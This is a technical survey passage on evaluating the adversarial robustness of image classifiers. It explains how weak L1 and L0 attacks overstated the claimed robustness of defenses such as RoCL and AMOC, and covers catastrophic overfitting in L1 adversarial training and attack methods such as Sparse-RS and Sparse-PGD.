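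The search relies only partly on luck, because the network must still follow a broad trend from image to image to classify images it has never seen. Over larger distances, this trend can be detectable despite the small-scale jumps, so large random changes that reduce the margin tend to lead in a useful direction.

The gradient attacks still broke some images that the Square Attack missed, which lowered robust accuracy from 20.2% to 16.9%. Even 16.9% is probably too high, because L1-AutoAttack runs the Square Attack only once, and under L∞, 30 runs cut the accuracy of k-winners-take-all much further than one run did. This defense also prompted AutoAttack's automatic masking warning.

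### The adaptive re-test of 2020

Tramèr and colleagues had already broken the defense under L∞, the norm for which Xiao and colleagues claimed robustness. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), they ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation, and used averaging to estimate the gradient better. Accuracy fell substantially below the original claim, as it did for the other twelve defenses in their study.

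Averaging works for much the same reason that training does. The loss at a single point may jump under the slightest change, but its average over many points near the image changes smoothly because no single jump affects it much. An attacker can use the slope of this average, which follows the broad trend of the loss, in place of the network's own gradient.

Xiao and colleagues had considered an attack that replaces their rule with a smooth approximation, but thought it would fail. They knew of no good approximation, and expected the errors of any approximation to build up from layer to layer. That argument applies to an attacker who replaces the rule separately in every layer. Averaging the output of the whole network doesn't require replacing any layers, so it avoids these errors.

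Adversarial training did not make the defense robust either. Tramèr and colleagues cite k-winners-take-all as an example of the common mistake of training against an attack too weak to find adversarial examples reliably. The training used eight-step PGD, which relied on the same misleading gradients as the attacks in the evaluation.

Tramèr and colleagues also suggested that a black-box attacker with query access might do well against this defense, but they did not test this, according to *Beware the Black-Box*. The Square Attack results under L1 and L∞ support their suggestion.

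### How the contrastive models work

RoCL and AMOC have no component designed to disrupt gradients. Both begin with contrastive learning. The network receives two randomly altered copies of an image, which may be cropped, flipped or recoloured, and turns each into a list of numbers called a representation. Training pulls the two representations together and pushes them away from those of other images. In RoCL, the loss for one copy is

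loss = −log( S₊ / (S₊ + S₋) )

where S₊ adds up exp(similarity/τ) over the other copies of the same image, S₋ does so over copies of other images, and τ is a constant, 0.5 in this case. The loss is low when the network matches copies of the same image and tells different images apart.

Kim and colleagues added an attack that needs no labels. PGD takes seven steps within an L∞ limit of 8/255 to change a copy of each image so that the contrastive loss rises and the network confuses the copy with a different image. The network then learns to give the attacked copy the same representation as unattacked copies of the same image. In the version with the 81.18% result, Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the network with ordinary adversarial training on labeled images and kept the contrastive loss as an additional term.

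RoCL compares each image only with the others in its batch of 512. Xu and Yang wanted more comparisons without larger batches, so AMOC also stores representations from earlier batches. It has two memories of 32,768 representations each, one for clean images and one for attacked ones. After 1,000 passes through the training images, Xu and Yang fine-tuned the whole network for 40 passes with adversarial training.

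Training used only L∞ attacks, so the L1 results concern robustness to a kind of attack that neither model was trained on. Kim and colleagues emphasized this, and took RoCL's high scores under L1 and L2 as a sign that their approach was a more fundamental solution to attacks in general.

### What the original L1 tests measured

Both papers used PGD for their L1 tests, at the same limit as the re-test.

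| | RoCL | AMOC |
|---|---|---|
| L1 limits tested | 7.84 and 12 | 12 |
| PGD steps | 20, 40 or 100 | 50 |
| L1 step size | not stated | 1.2 |
| Reported at 12 | 81.18% | 59.63% |
| L1-AutoAttack at 12 | 15.1% (retrained) | 7.6% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, original attack | 55.74% | 52.44% |

The pixel scale is also the same, so a difference in units can't explain the gaps. Both papers give their L∞ limit as 8/255 or its decimal equivalent, which fits pixel values between 0 and 1, and the 7.84 in the RoCL tests is 2000/255. Kim and colleagues list three step counts for PGD in general but don't say which they used for L1.

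For AMOC, Croce and Hein used Xu and Yang's published model, so the drop from 59.63% to 7.6% is a direct comparison. The comparison for RoCL is less direct because Kim and colleagues declined to share their trained models for privacy reasons, and Croce and Hein trained new ones with the official code. For the version they chose, they matched the original robust accuracy under the original evaluation code, but accuracy on unaltered images was 81.9% instead of 91.34%. The original model might therefore have scored somewhat higher than 15.1%, but a difference of about nine points on unaltered images can't plausibly explain a 66-point gap under attack.

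The strongest evidence against the original tests is the last row of the table. Both papers attacked a network with ordinary L∞ adversarial training, and it kept more than half its accuracy. L1-AutoAttack left a ResNet-50 trained this way with only 4.9% accuracy. Differences in network size and training details are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 50 points. The original attacks apparently overstated L1 robustness even for networks without contrastive pre-training.

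The RoCL results are also hard to reconcile with one another. An L2 change of 0.25 has an L1 size of at most 13.9, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates and 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 13.9. Any attack that succeeds within that L2 limit therefore also succeeds within an L1 limit of 13.9. The reported accuracy at the L2 limit was 70.75%, so the true L1 accuracy at 13.9 can't be higher. If the L1 figures were right, accuracy would fall by only 1.9 points as the limit rose from 7.84 to 12, and then by more than 10 points between 12 and 13.9.

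Some of the L1 scores also vary in ways that are hard to explain. The recipe that gave 81.18% on a ResNet-18 gave 64.56% on a ResNet-50. Without the contrastive loss in fine-tuning, the ResNet-50 scored higher, at 79.22% compared with 56.07% for the ResNet-18. A weak attack could produce such swings if it worked better on some networks than on others.

### A likely fault in the original attacks

Neither paper describes how its L1 attack divided a step among coordinates. Croce and Hein varied this choice in SLIDE and found that it can make a very large difference. The figures below are for one run of 100 steps at a limit of 12.

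| Coordinates moved per step | RoCL, retrained | AMOC | L∞-trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.4% | 35.3% | 34.0% |
| 9 | 30.6% | 24.9% | 23.6% |
| 31 | 25.1% | 18.2% | 14.2% |
| 92 | 34.9% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| 307 | 58.3% | 58.2% | 59.4% |

With 307 coordinates per step, SLIDE left all three models with between 58% and 60% accuracy. This is close to the 59.63% that Xu and Yang reported for AMOC, and not far above what both papers reported for ordinary adversarial training. If the original attacks spread their steps over hundreds or thousands of coordinates, that alone could explain most of these figures.

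Spreading the change across many coordinates works poorly against these models because of their L∞ training. A budget of 12 divided evenly among 383 or more coordinates changes each by less than 8/255, which is within the L∞ limit used in training, so the models have learned to resist such changes. The same budget divided among two dozen coordinates changes each by about 0.5, sixteen times that limit.

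This explanation fits AMOC better than RoCL, because it doesn't account for the original RoCL model's 25-point lead over ordinary adversarial training in the same tests. That model may have had gradients that were hard for PGD to use, or the attack may have had some other fault. Nobody outside the group can check this without the original model.

The models that Croce and Hein tested show no sign of gradient masking. L1-APGD, which follows gradients, reduced robust accuracy to 15.4% on the retrained RoCL and 7.7% on AMOC, while the black-box Square Attack reduced it only to 36.0% and 32.0%. The models' gradients therefore led reliably to adversarial examples when an attack used them well. The Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients, also left lower robust accuracy than the original PGD attacks had, at 54.9% and 57.0%. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one usually suggests a problem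 with the model, but here the problem was that the original PGD attacks were weak.

L1-AutoAttack did not exist when the two papers appeared, but older attacks could have exposed the problem. EAD, SLIDE and B&B were all available by 2019, and each reduced the accuracy of both models to below 25%. For L∞, Xu and Yang had used the standard AutoAttack, which reduced accuracy to 47.71%, compared with 52.89% under their own PGD attack. They had no comparable check for L1.

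RoCL may have a small advantage under L1. The retrained copy kept 15.1%, compared with 4.9% for the L∞-trained ResNet-50. But AMOC, which also used contrastive pre-training, kept only 7.6%. The three networks also differ in several other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that contrastive pre-training helps.

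## Adversarial training against L1 attacks

RoCL and AMOC were trained only against L∞ attacks, which left both models weak under L1. The obvious remedy is to train on L1 attacks instead, which had worked for Tramèr and Boneh on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, early models trained this way resisted the attack used in their training but few others.

### Two early failures

Besides AVG and MSD, Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on their L1 version of PGD alone. Croce and Hein report that this led to severe gradient masking and that the model's robust accuracy at an L1 limit of 12 was below 8%. AVG and MSD, which also trained on L∞ and L2 attacks, had robust accuracy above 46% at the same limit, even under L1-AutoAttack.

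Liu, Tang and colleagues reported a similar result in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020). Their model trained on L1-PGD had less than half the robust accuracy under the B&B attack that it had under L1-PGD. They too got their best L1 results by training against several norms at once.

Both groups reported these failures themselves, so neither case is a refuted claim. But testing either model only with the attack used in training would have greatly overstated its robustness.

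### Catastrophic overfitting

Researchers call this kind of failure catastrophic overfitting. The model still resists the attack used in training, even on test images, but a stronger attack within the same limit almost always succeeds. This gap between the two attacks appears on both training and test images, unlike ordinary overfitting, where the model does worse on test images than on training images.

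Wong, Rice and Kolter described the problem in *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020) for L∞ training with a one-step attack. Robustness to PGD disappeared abruptly partway through training, while robustness to the one-step attack remained. The L∞ model that Gomes tested shows the same pattern, since it resisted only a one-step attack. The problem also affects L0 training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, by Zhong, Huang and Liu, reports that remedies developed for other norms do not properly fix it there.

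Under L1, catastrophic overfitting can occur even when the training attack takes many steps. Croce and Hein showed this by training a CIFAR-10 classifier on SLIDE with ten steps, a limit of 12 and the default 31 coordinates per step. They tracked its robust accuracy over 30 passes through the training images, under both the same ten-step SLIDE and L1-APGD with 100 steps.

At first the classifier resisted both L1-APGD and SLIDE. Around iteration 4,000, its robust accuracy under L1-APGD dropped close to zero on both training and test images, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. When Croce and Hein trained with ten steps of L1-APGD instead, robust accuracy did not collapse under either attack.

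L1-APGD runs for ten times as many steps as SLIDE in this comparison, but that can't explain the collapse, because the classifier trained on L1-APGD stayed robust to the same two attacks. It also stayed robust to much longer runs of SLIDE, EAD and B&B.

The experiment also shows how easily a developer could miss the problem. Robust accuracy under the training attack is the easiest figure to monitor, because training already produces it, but it did not show the drop. Occasionally testing with a different attack would have revealed the drop when it happened.

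### Sparse steps as the likely cause

Croce and Hein say they have no final explanation, but they suspect that SLIDE's adversarial examples are too similar. SLIDE changes the same number of coordinates at every step for every image, so the final perturbations all have roughly the same sparsity, and training covers only a small part of what the L1 limit allows. The training loss can then fall without the model becoming generally robust, either because the model resists only perturbations of that sparsity or because its gradients become distorted so that the 31 coordinates SLIDE picks are harmless.

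A second experiment partly supports this. When Croce and Hein had SLIDE move 5% of the coordinates per step (about 154), the collapse did not occur, but the resulting model was only about 50% robust, compared with 59.7% for the one trained on L1-APGD. They attribute the difference to the weakness of the attack, since SLIDE usually does worse when it moves more than 31 coordinates per step.

For training, they also started L1-APGD at 5% of the coordinates instead of the 20% it uses in evaluations. A denser start may therefore be enough to prevent the collapse, and the adaptive settings may account for the other ten points or so. The experiment doesn't isolate these effects, because the two attacks also differ in their projection and step sizes.

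Tramèr and Boneh had already noticed in 2019 that fixing the number of coordinates leads to overfitting. They proposed drawing the number at random and taking 20 steps. But randomness may not help if the range is narrow. The L1 attack of Maini and colleagues varies the number only between 5 and 20, so its updates are always very sparse. If they trained their L1-only model with this attack, as seems likely, that much variation did not prevent the failure.

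The success of multi-norm training fits the same explanation. An L∞ attack typically changes nearly every coordinate by a small amount, so a model trained on L∞ and L1 attacks together can't get a low training loss by resisting sparse changes alone.

In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Jiang, Liu and colleagues reach a similar but broader diagnosis. They blame coordinate descent, which puts each step entirely into the few coordinates with the largest gradients. They argue that this strongly biases the attack towards sparse changes, and that a model that overfits to those changes becomes vulnerable to relatively dense ones. They also find that catastrophic overfitting is more likely under L1 than under L2 or L∞.

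Their account would explain Croce and Hein's experiment. In an evaluation, L1-APGD begins by moving 614 coordinates per step, so it can reach dense changes that SLIDE would miss. But Croce and Hein did not report the density of the changes that broke the collapsed model, so this explanation is an inference.

But coordinate descent can't be the only cause, because L1-APGD also selects the coordinates with the largest gradients, and models trained on it stayed robust in both groups' experiments. The number of coordinates the attack changes, and how much that number varies, must also matter.

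### Fast-EG-L1

Jiang and colleagues wanted a training method that avoids catastrophic overfitting and needs only one attack step per update. Their solution, Fast-EG-L1, drops the selection of coordinates and follows the gradient itself, as an L2 attack would:

Δ_new = P( Δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂ )

Here Δ is the change to the image, g is the gradient of the loss, ‖g‖₂ is its L2 norm, and P projects the result back to the L1 limit. The step size α is √ε, which is also the L2 norm of the most concentrated change the box constraint permits. At ε = 12, that change moves 12 coordinates by 1 each.

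The number of changed coordinates now depends on the gradient. Suppose an image has four coordinates and the limit is 1, so that α is also 1, and ignore the box. If the gradient divided by its L2 size is roughly (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1), its values add up to 1.7, which exceeds the limit. The projection therefore subtracts 0.2 from each value, stopping at zero, and the change becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0). If the gradient is flat, with 0.5 everywhere, the projection subtracts 0.25 and all four coordinates change by 0.25. A coordinate-descent step set to move two coordinates would give (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) in the first case and would have to pick two coordinates arbitrarily in the second.

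Jiang and colleagues also train at a larger limit than the one they test. On CIFAR-10, with a test limit of 12, the choice of training limit made a large difference:

| Training limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 69.70% | 38.15% |
| 18 | 78.35% | 48.85% |
| 24 | 76.14% | 50.27% |
| 30 | 72.77% | 49.63% |
| 36 | 70.05% | 48.10% |

They chose to train at twice the test limit. The first row is odd, because training against smaller changes normally reduces accuracy on unaltered images less, and here it reduced it the most. Training at 12 may have been unstable for a separate reason. In any case, replacing coordinate descent did not give a good result without the larger limit.

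The next table compares Fast-EG-L1 with other training methods under L1-AutoAttack. FGSM-RS takes one step from a random starting point, N-FGSM adds noise to the image before the step, and NuAT adds a penalty when the model's outputs for the original and altered images differ. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, limit 12 | CIFAR-100, limit 6 | ImageNet-100, limit 72 | Hours on CIFAR-10 |
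|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD | 55.77% | 42.18% | – | 2.58 |
| Fast-EG-L1 | 50.27% | 38.03% | 46.74% | 0.67 |
| NuAT | 48.35% | 36.46% | 45.82% | 1.01 |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 35.79% | 30.28% | 0.65 |
| FGSM-RS | 36.29% | 33.23% | 36.64% | 0.76 |

Fast-EG-L1 was the best of the fast methods on all three datasets, though it led NuAT by at most two points. None of the other fast methods ended near zero, so the table doesn't show the total collapse that Croce and Hein saw with SLIDE. Training on L1-APGD gave 5.5 points more than Fast-EG-L1 on CIFAR-10 but took almost four times as long.

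### The model trained on L1-APGD

Croce and Hein's own model did better still, with 60.3% robust accuracy under L1-AutoAttack at a limit of 12. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 passes through the data, using ten steps of L1-APGD without the phases at larger limits. The model classified 87.1% of unaltered images correctly, so it was more accurate and more robust than AVG, MSD and MNG-AC.

In 2021, they described it as the most L1-robust model they knew of at this limit. Jiang and colleagues later reported lower results, even when they trained with L1-APGD. The gap of about 4.5 points between the two L1-APGD models presumably comes from differences in the network or the training schedule.

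A weakness of the 60.3% figure is that L1-APGD was both the training attack and the main part of the evaluation. If the model had overfitted to L1-APGD, L1-AutoAttack would overstate its robustness, as SLIDE did for the collapsed model. The older attacks provide a check because none of them were used in training. Together they left a robust accuracy of 59.7%, and B&B alone left 59.9%.

The difference of 0.6 points means that the older attacks broke at least six of the 1,000 test images that L1-AutoAttack had failed to break. Croce and Hein's suspicion of slight overfitting to L1-APGD may be right, but the evidence is thin:

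- L1-AutoAttack trailed the older attacks by 0.7 points on AMOC, which had no L1 training at all.
- At a limit of 8, L1-AutoAttack and the older attacks both left the model with 70.6%.
- At a limit of 16, in a test with short runs, L1-APGD left 50.6% and the best older attack, B&B, left 52.7%. Overfitting to L1-APGD should have put it at a disadvantage.

The model led MNG-AC by 8.4 points under L1-AutoAttack and by 7.9 points under the older attacks, so its lead hardly depends on the choice of attacks. The 7.9-point figure is safer to quote because it doesn't rely on the attack used in training.

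### Limiting the change to each coordinate

These comparisons show that L1-APGD misses very little on CIFAR-10 models at the usual limit. The gap was much bigger in a test on larger images. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how well L1 attacks work without large changes to single coordinates. They kept the L1 limit and capped the change to each coordinate at values from 64/255 down to 2/255.

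They tested L1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts its limit as it runs. To enforce the cap, they changed only the projection. In the capped version of Croce and Hein's exact projection, a coordinate can change by at most the smaller of the cap and the room left in the box.

In all 18 combinations of attack and undefended model, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under some cap of 32/255 or less. An attacker can therefore usually replace a few large changes with many small ones.

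In some cases, the cap made the attack more successful. The largest increase was on ViT-B/16, an undefended vision transformer that classifies ImageNet images. At an L1 limit of 20, L1-APGD without the cap fooled it on 63.50% of the images it had classified correctly. With a cap of 32/255, the success rate rose to 78.75%.

Every change that satisfies both the L1 limit and the cap also satisfies the L1 limit alone, so each success with the cap is also a valid adversarial example for the uncapped test. A perfect attack would therefore do at least as well without the cap as with it.

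The classifier labeled 800 of the 1,000 test images correctly before the attack. L1-APGD found adversarial examples for 508 of them without the cap and 630 with it, so the uncapped run missed permitted adversarial examples for at least 122 images. An evaluator relying on the uncapped run would have reported a robust accuracy of 29.2%, when the true value is at most 17.0%.

The failure on ViT-B/16 was specific to L1-APGD. Without a cap, SLIDE succeeded on 71.12% of the images and FMN on 76.00%, and neither gained from the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of its success. L1-APGD had only one run of 100 steps, and the classifier had no defense that could have masked its gradients. L1-APGD most likely failed because it concentrated its changes on too few coordinates. With each coordinate's change capped at 32/255, using the full L1 limit of 20 requires changing at least 160 coordinates.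 Smaller changes also keep the attack where the gradient is more reliable.

Measurements on another ImageNet classifier, an undefended ResNet-50, show how concentrated these changes can be. Shirian and colleagues ran L1-APGD with the change to each coordinate capped at 4/255. For each image where this succeeded, they reran the attack without the cap, using the L1 norm of the capped attack's perturbation as the limit. The largest change to any coordinate had a median of 0.46 without the cap and 0.016 with it. The uncapped attack succeeded on 96.95% of these images and failed on the remaining 20 or so, even though the capped attack had already found an adversarial example within the same L1 limit.

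The same measurements are relevant to the explanation of catastrophic overfitting. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) points out that Croce and Hein never independently measured how sparse L1-APGD's changes are. Shirian and colleagues calculated an effective number of changed coordinates, which gives less weight to coordinates that change only a little. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the median was 37 for uncapped L1-APGD and 38 for uncapped SLIDE.

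If the two attacks are as similar during training as in these measurements, L1-APGD's advantage can't come from making denser changes on the typical image. It might come from greater variation between images, as Croce and Hein suggest. But the measurements come from 100-step attacks on an ordinary network with limits of at most 4, so they don't show how ten-step attacks behave during training with a limit of 12.

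### More runs and stronger attacks

Shirian and colleagues tested whether more computation closes the gap on the ResNet-50, but not on ViT-B/16, where the gap was largest. They ran L1-APGD five times, with an L1 limit of 20, on 700 images that the ResNet-50 classified correctly, and kept the result with the highest loss for each image. They compared attacks with no cap to attacks with a cap of 64/255.

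| Attack | Success without a cap | Success with a cap of 64/255 |
|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD, 1 run | 88.71% | 92.71% |
| L1-APGD, 3 runs | 91.71% | 94.00% |
| L1-APGD, 5 runs | 92.43% | 94.43% |
| FMN, 500 steps | 90.29% | 95.00% |

Repeating the attack halved the gap between the capped and uncapped versions, from 4 points to 2, which supports the view that the uncapped attack had not searched enough. But five runs without the cap still did slightly worse than one run with it. After five runs, only the capped attack had succeeded on 18 images, and only the uncapped one on four. An imbalance this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. FMN, with 500 steps, also did better with the cap.

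The four images that only the uncapped attack broke may need a change larger than 64/255 somewhere, or the capped attack may have missed them. There is no such doubt about the other 18, because adversarial examples found by the capped attack are also valid without the cap.

A further test compared the uncapped attacks with L1-AutoAttack on 1,000 images that an undefended CIFAR-10 network classified correctly. At a limit of 4, the full ensemble succeeded on 98.50%, a single run of L1-APGD on 96.20% and FMN on 95.70%. The single attacks were reasonably strong in that setting, but this is weak evidence about ViT-B/16, a different kind of network that works on much larger images. The full ensemble might have found many of the 122 missed examples on that network, especially since SLIDE and FMN did better than L1-APGD without a cap.

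An attack's success also depends on how it enforces the cap. On the CIFAR-10 network, L1-APGD succeeded on about 92% of images when it respected a cap of 16/255 throughout. When Shirian and colleagues ran it without the cap and clipped the large changes afterwards, it succeeded on 46.72%. FMN's success rate fell from about 92% to 3.83%. Clipping at the end leaves part of the L1 budget unused, as it did in SLIDE.

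### Capped attacks on adversarially trained models

The cap made little difference to models whose training included L1 attacks. At a limit of 4, L1-APGD without a cap broke 8.65% of the images that Croce and Hein's model had classified correctly, and a cap of 32/255 reduced this to 8.35%. On MSD, a cap of 64/255 reduced the figure from 12.14% to 11.96%. SLIDE broke 12.82% on MSD, so the single run of L1-APGD missed at least 50 breakable images among the 8,174 in that test. The gaps between capped and uncapped attacks are far smaller than the one on ViT-B/16, and they give no sign that dense changes break either model as would be expected from catastrophic overfitting.

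Models trained against L∞ attacks behaved differently. On an L∞-trained ImageNet transformer, L1-APGD succeeded on 20.79% of images without a cap, and every cap lowered that rate by more than 5% in relative terms. Training had made the model resistant to small changes across the whole image, so the attack needed large ones. SLIDE succeeded on only 6.02% of images without a cap.

No single cap therefore suits every model, and an evaluator can't know in advance whether one will help. But every adversarial example found under a cap also satisfies the plain L1 limit, so the evaluator can add a few capped runs to an existing ensemble.

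## Models trained with PGD0 and the Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble

Early adversarial training against L0 attacks failed much as training on SLIDE did against L1 attacks. In 2019, Croce and Hein introduced PGD₀, a version of PGD for L0 limits. They reported that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on it resisted ten-pixel changes more than three times as often as classifiers trained in other ways. In 2024, Zhong and Liu trained new classifiers the same way and attacked them with changes to 20 pixels. One had a robust accuracy of 56.0% under PGD₀ but 2.4% under Sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of three stronger attacks. Another's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 4.5%.

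### PGD₀ and CornerSearch

Each iteration of PGD₀ takes a gradient step that moves every pixel, then restores all but k of them:

z = x + η · g / ‖g‖₁, then x_new = P( z )

Here x is the current image, g is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values, so the movements in one step always add up to η. The projection P clips every colour value to between 0 and 1, then calculates a gain for each pixel:

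gain = ‖a − o‖₂² − ‖a − c‖₂²

In this formula, a is the pixel's colour after the gradient step, o its original colour and c its clipped colour. PGD₀ keeps the clipped colours of the k pixels with the largest gains and restores the rest. The result is the nearest image that satisfies both the L0 limit and the box constraint, so PGD₀ avoids the clipping mistake of the early L1 attacks.

CornerSearch, which Croce and Hein published in the same paper, uses only the model's class scores. It has two stages:

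1. Change one pixel of the original image at a time to each of the eight extreme colours, in which every channel is 0 or 1. For each wrong class, rank these changes by how far they raise its score relative to that of the correct class.
2. Draw several changes from the top of a ranking, apply them together and check the model's answer. Start with two pixels and allow more until the model is wrong or the number reaches a maximum.

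On CIFAR-10, the first stage takes 8,192 queries. In the second, the attack draws from the top N changes, usually 100, and picks the i-th ranked change with probability (2N − 2i + 1)/N². With N = 100, the first change has a 2% chance on each draw and the hundredth has a 0.01% chance. Each draw is independent of the previous ones, so CornerSearch can't get stuck. Its weakness is that the ranking measures each pixel's effect on the original image, which may change once other pixels have changed.

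On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, CornerSearch needed to change a median of two pixels, compared with 12 for SparseFool. SparseFool approximates the boundary between classes as flat and searches for a small L1 change that crosses it. This tends to alter few pixels but doesn't minimise their number.

### What Croce and Hein reported

For adversarial training, Croce and Hein ran ten steps of PGD₀ per update with a limit of 20 pixels. They then tested the CIFAR-10 models on 500 images with a limit of 10 pixels.

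| Training | Unaltered images | SparseFool | Pointwise Attack | PGD₀ | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 57.0% | 15.2% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| L∞ | 79.9% | 57.6% | 28.6% | 22.6% | 10.8% |
| L2 | 80.4% | 60.6% | 37.6% | 25.4% | 13.8% |
| PGD₀ | 82.3% | 63.8% | 64.2% | 54.8% | 46.0% |

This was a fairly careful evaluation for its time, because it included two black-box attacks and the claim was based on the lowest figure, 46.0%. CornerSearch did better than PGD₀ on all four models, including the undefended one, which suggests that PGD₀ was a weak attack in general.

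The MNIST results are a clearer warning, because the model trained with PGD₀ had apparently learned to resist the particular changes that PGD₀ finds. With 15 pixels changed, PGD₀ was stronger than CornerSearch on the undefended and L2-trained models. On the model trained with PGD₀, CornerSearch was stronger, reducing accuracy to 39.8%, while PGD₀ reduced it only to 74.6%.

### Why PGD₀ gets stuck

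PGD₀ loses the progress made on a pixel when the projection restores its original value. For example, suppose a grey image has two black pixels and the attack may change only one pixel. The attack has already turned the first one white, and the gradient there is now zero. The second has a large gradient, and the next step raises it from 0 to 0.8. The gains are 1 for the first pixel and 0.64 for the second, so the projection restores the second to black. The image is now the same as before the step, so every later iteration computes the same gradient, makes the same move and undoes it.

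In general, a new black pixel replaces one that has gone from black to white only if the step moves the new pixel upwards by at least 1 more than it moves the old one. In their tests, Zhong and Liu used a step size η of about 471, which moves each of the 3,072 coordinates by 0.15 on average. The new pixel's gradient must then exceed the old pixel's by more than six times the average size of a coordinate's gradient.

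A larger step makes exchanges easier. If the second pixel in the example moved by 1.6, its gain would be 2.2 and it would replace the first. But the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a full change from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that on one L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model, the gradient predicted that adding the highest-ranked unused pixel would lower the margin by 0.461 on average, while the true reduction was 0.072.

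PGD₀ therefore has trouble with any step size, because small steps leave the first selection of pixels in place and large steps replace it based on poor predictions. Random restarts help only a little if each run soon settles on its own set of pixels.

### Sparse-RS

Random search avoids the problem because it tries complete changes and measures what they do. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, built an attack on this idea. With a limit of k pixels, it works as follows:

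1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour, with every channel at 0 or 1.
2. Pick some of the changed pixels at random and restore them. Pick the same number of unchanged pixels and give them random extreme colours. The other changed pixels keep their colours.
3. Query the model. Keep the new image if the loss improves, and otherwise return to the previous one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model is wrong or the queries run out.

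The attack always changes k pixels to extreme colours, since larger changes should fool the model sooner. Every image it tries satisfies the limit, so it needs no projection.

The attack exchanges fewer pixels in step 2 as the run proceeds, much as a gradient attack reduces its step size. The schedule depends on one setting, the initial fraction. With Zhong and Liu's value of 0.8, a limit of 20 pixels and 10,000 queries, the attack exchanges eight pixels at a time for the first 50 queries, four until query 200, three until query 1,000, two until query 4,000 and one for the rest of the run. Large exchanges explore different parts of the image, but late in the run they would usually discard more useful pixels than they add.

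The search is much faster because it keeps each improvement. Croce and colleagues proved a bound for a linear model with binary features, where the attack swaps one feature at a time. With 1,024 features, the attack needs at most about 1,250 queries on average to find 20 of the 100 most damaging features. An attacker who drew 20 new features for each query would succeed about once in 10²¹ attempts. Neural networks aren't linear, so the bound is only a guide to how the attack behaves on them.

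Sparse-RS did better than all the gradient attacks in its paper's pixel-based tests. On ImageNet with 50 changed pixels, it fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 95.8% of images, compared with 81.2% for PGD₀ and 72.0% for CornerSearch. CornerSearch had 600,000 queries per image and Sparse-RS had 10,000. On CIFAR-10 with 24 changed pixels, Sparse-RS reduced the robust accuracy of an L2-trained model to 14.3%, while PGD₀ reduced it to 31.3%.

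Croce and colleagues also re-tested Analysis by Synthesis, the MNIST defense whose L0 results rested mostly on the Pointwise Attack. They report robust accuracy under that attack of 69% for the ordinary version and 77% for the binary one, compared with 78% and 82% in the 2018 paper. Computing gradients for this defense takes too much computation because it runs an optimisation for every image, but random search uses only the model's scores. On 100 digits with up to 12 changed pixels, Sparse-RS reduced robust accuracy to 45% and 49%, 24 and 28 points lower than under the Pointwise Attack. Those gaps are larger than CornerSearch's results on other MNIST models would have suggested. On this defense, CornerSearch left the two versions at 71% and 72%.

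### Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu wanted an attack that could use gradients without getting stuck like PGD₀. Their attack, Sparse-PGD, splits the change to the image into two parts:

δ = p · m

For every pixel, p holds a colour change, and the mask m is 1 if the attack applies that change and 0 if it doesn't. At most k entries of m can be 1. An earlier attack, SAIF, used the same split but updated the two parts differently.

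The colour changes are easy to optimise because only the box constraint limits them. The attack treats them as it would under an L∞ limit and moves each one by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss:

p_new = B( p + α · sign(g_p) )

Here α is 0.25, g_p is a gradient explained below, and B clips the changes so that the resulting colours stay between 0 and 1. Four steps in the same direction can move a colour value from one end of its range to the other.

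The mask is harder to optimise because its entries can't change gradually. Sparse-PGD therefore gives every pixel a score s, which can be any number, and sets m to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores. It updates the scores by gradient ascent:

s_new = s + β · g_s / ‖g_s‖₂, where g_s = g · p · σ′(s)

In this formula, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the change δ, and the product g · p is summed over a pixel's three channels. This sum estimates how much the loss would rise if the attack applied the pixel's planned colour change in full. The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any score to between 0 and 1, and σ′ is its slope. The slope is close to zero for very high and very low scores, so those scores barely change. On CIFAR-10, β is 8, which changes a typical score by about 0.25 per step.

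The scores let an unselected pixel accumulate progress across steps, whereas PGD₀ discards that progress after every step. Suppose that k is 2 and four pixels have scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4. The mask selects the first two. If each step raises the third score by 0.08, the image doesn't change for two steps. After the third step the score is 0.54, so the mask selects the third pixel instead of the second and applies the third pixel's full planned colour change.

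The mask has no useful derivative with respect to the scores, because a small change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged and occasionally changes it abruptly. Sparse-PGD therefore ignores the selection step when it computes the gradient and differentiates the sigmoid instead. Attacks usually handle operations without a usable derivative this way, but here the operation is part of the attack rather than the model.

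There are two versions of the gradient for the colour changes:

- **Projected:** g_p = g · m. The attack updates only the colours of the pixels that the mask currently selects.
- **Unprojected:** g_p = g · σ(s). The attack updates the planned colours of all pixels, including those it isn't using.

The sigmoid is always positive and the update uses only the sign of g_p, so the unprojected version moves every colour by 0.25 whatever the pixel's score. A pixel's colour has therefore already been changed by the time it enters the mask, but that change relies on the gradient at the original colour, which may be wrong for a large change. The projected version concentrates on improving the pixels currently in the mask. Zhong and Liu describe this as a difference between exploration and exploitation, and found that neither version was better on every model.

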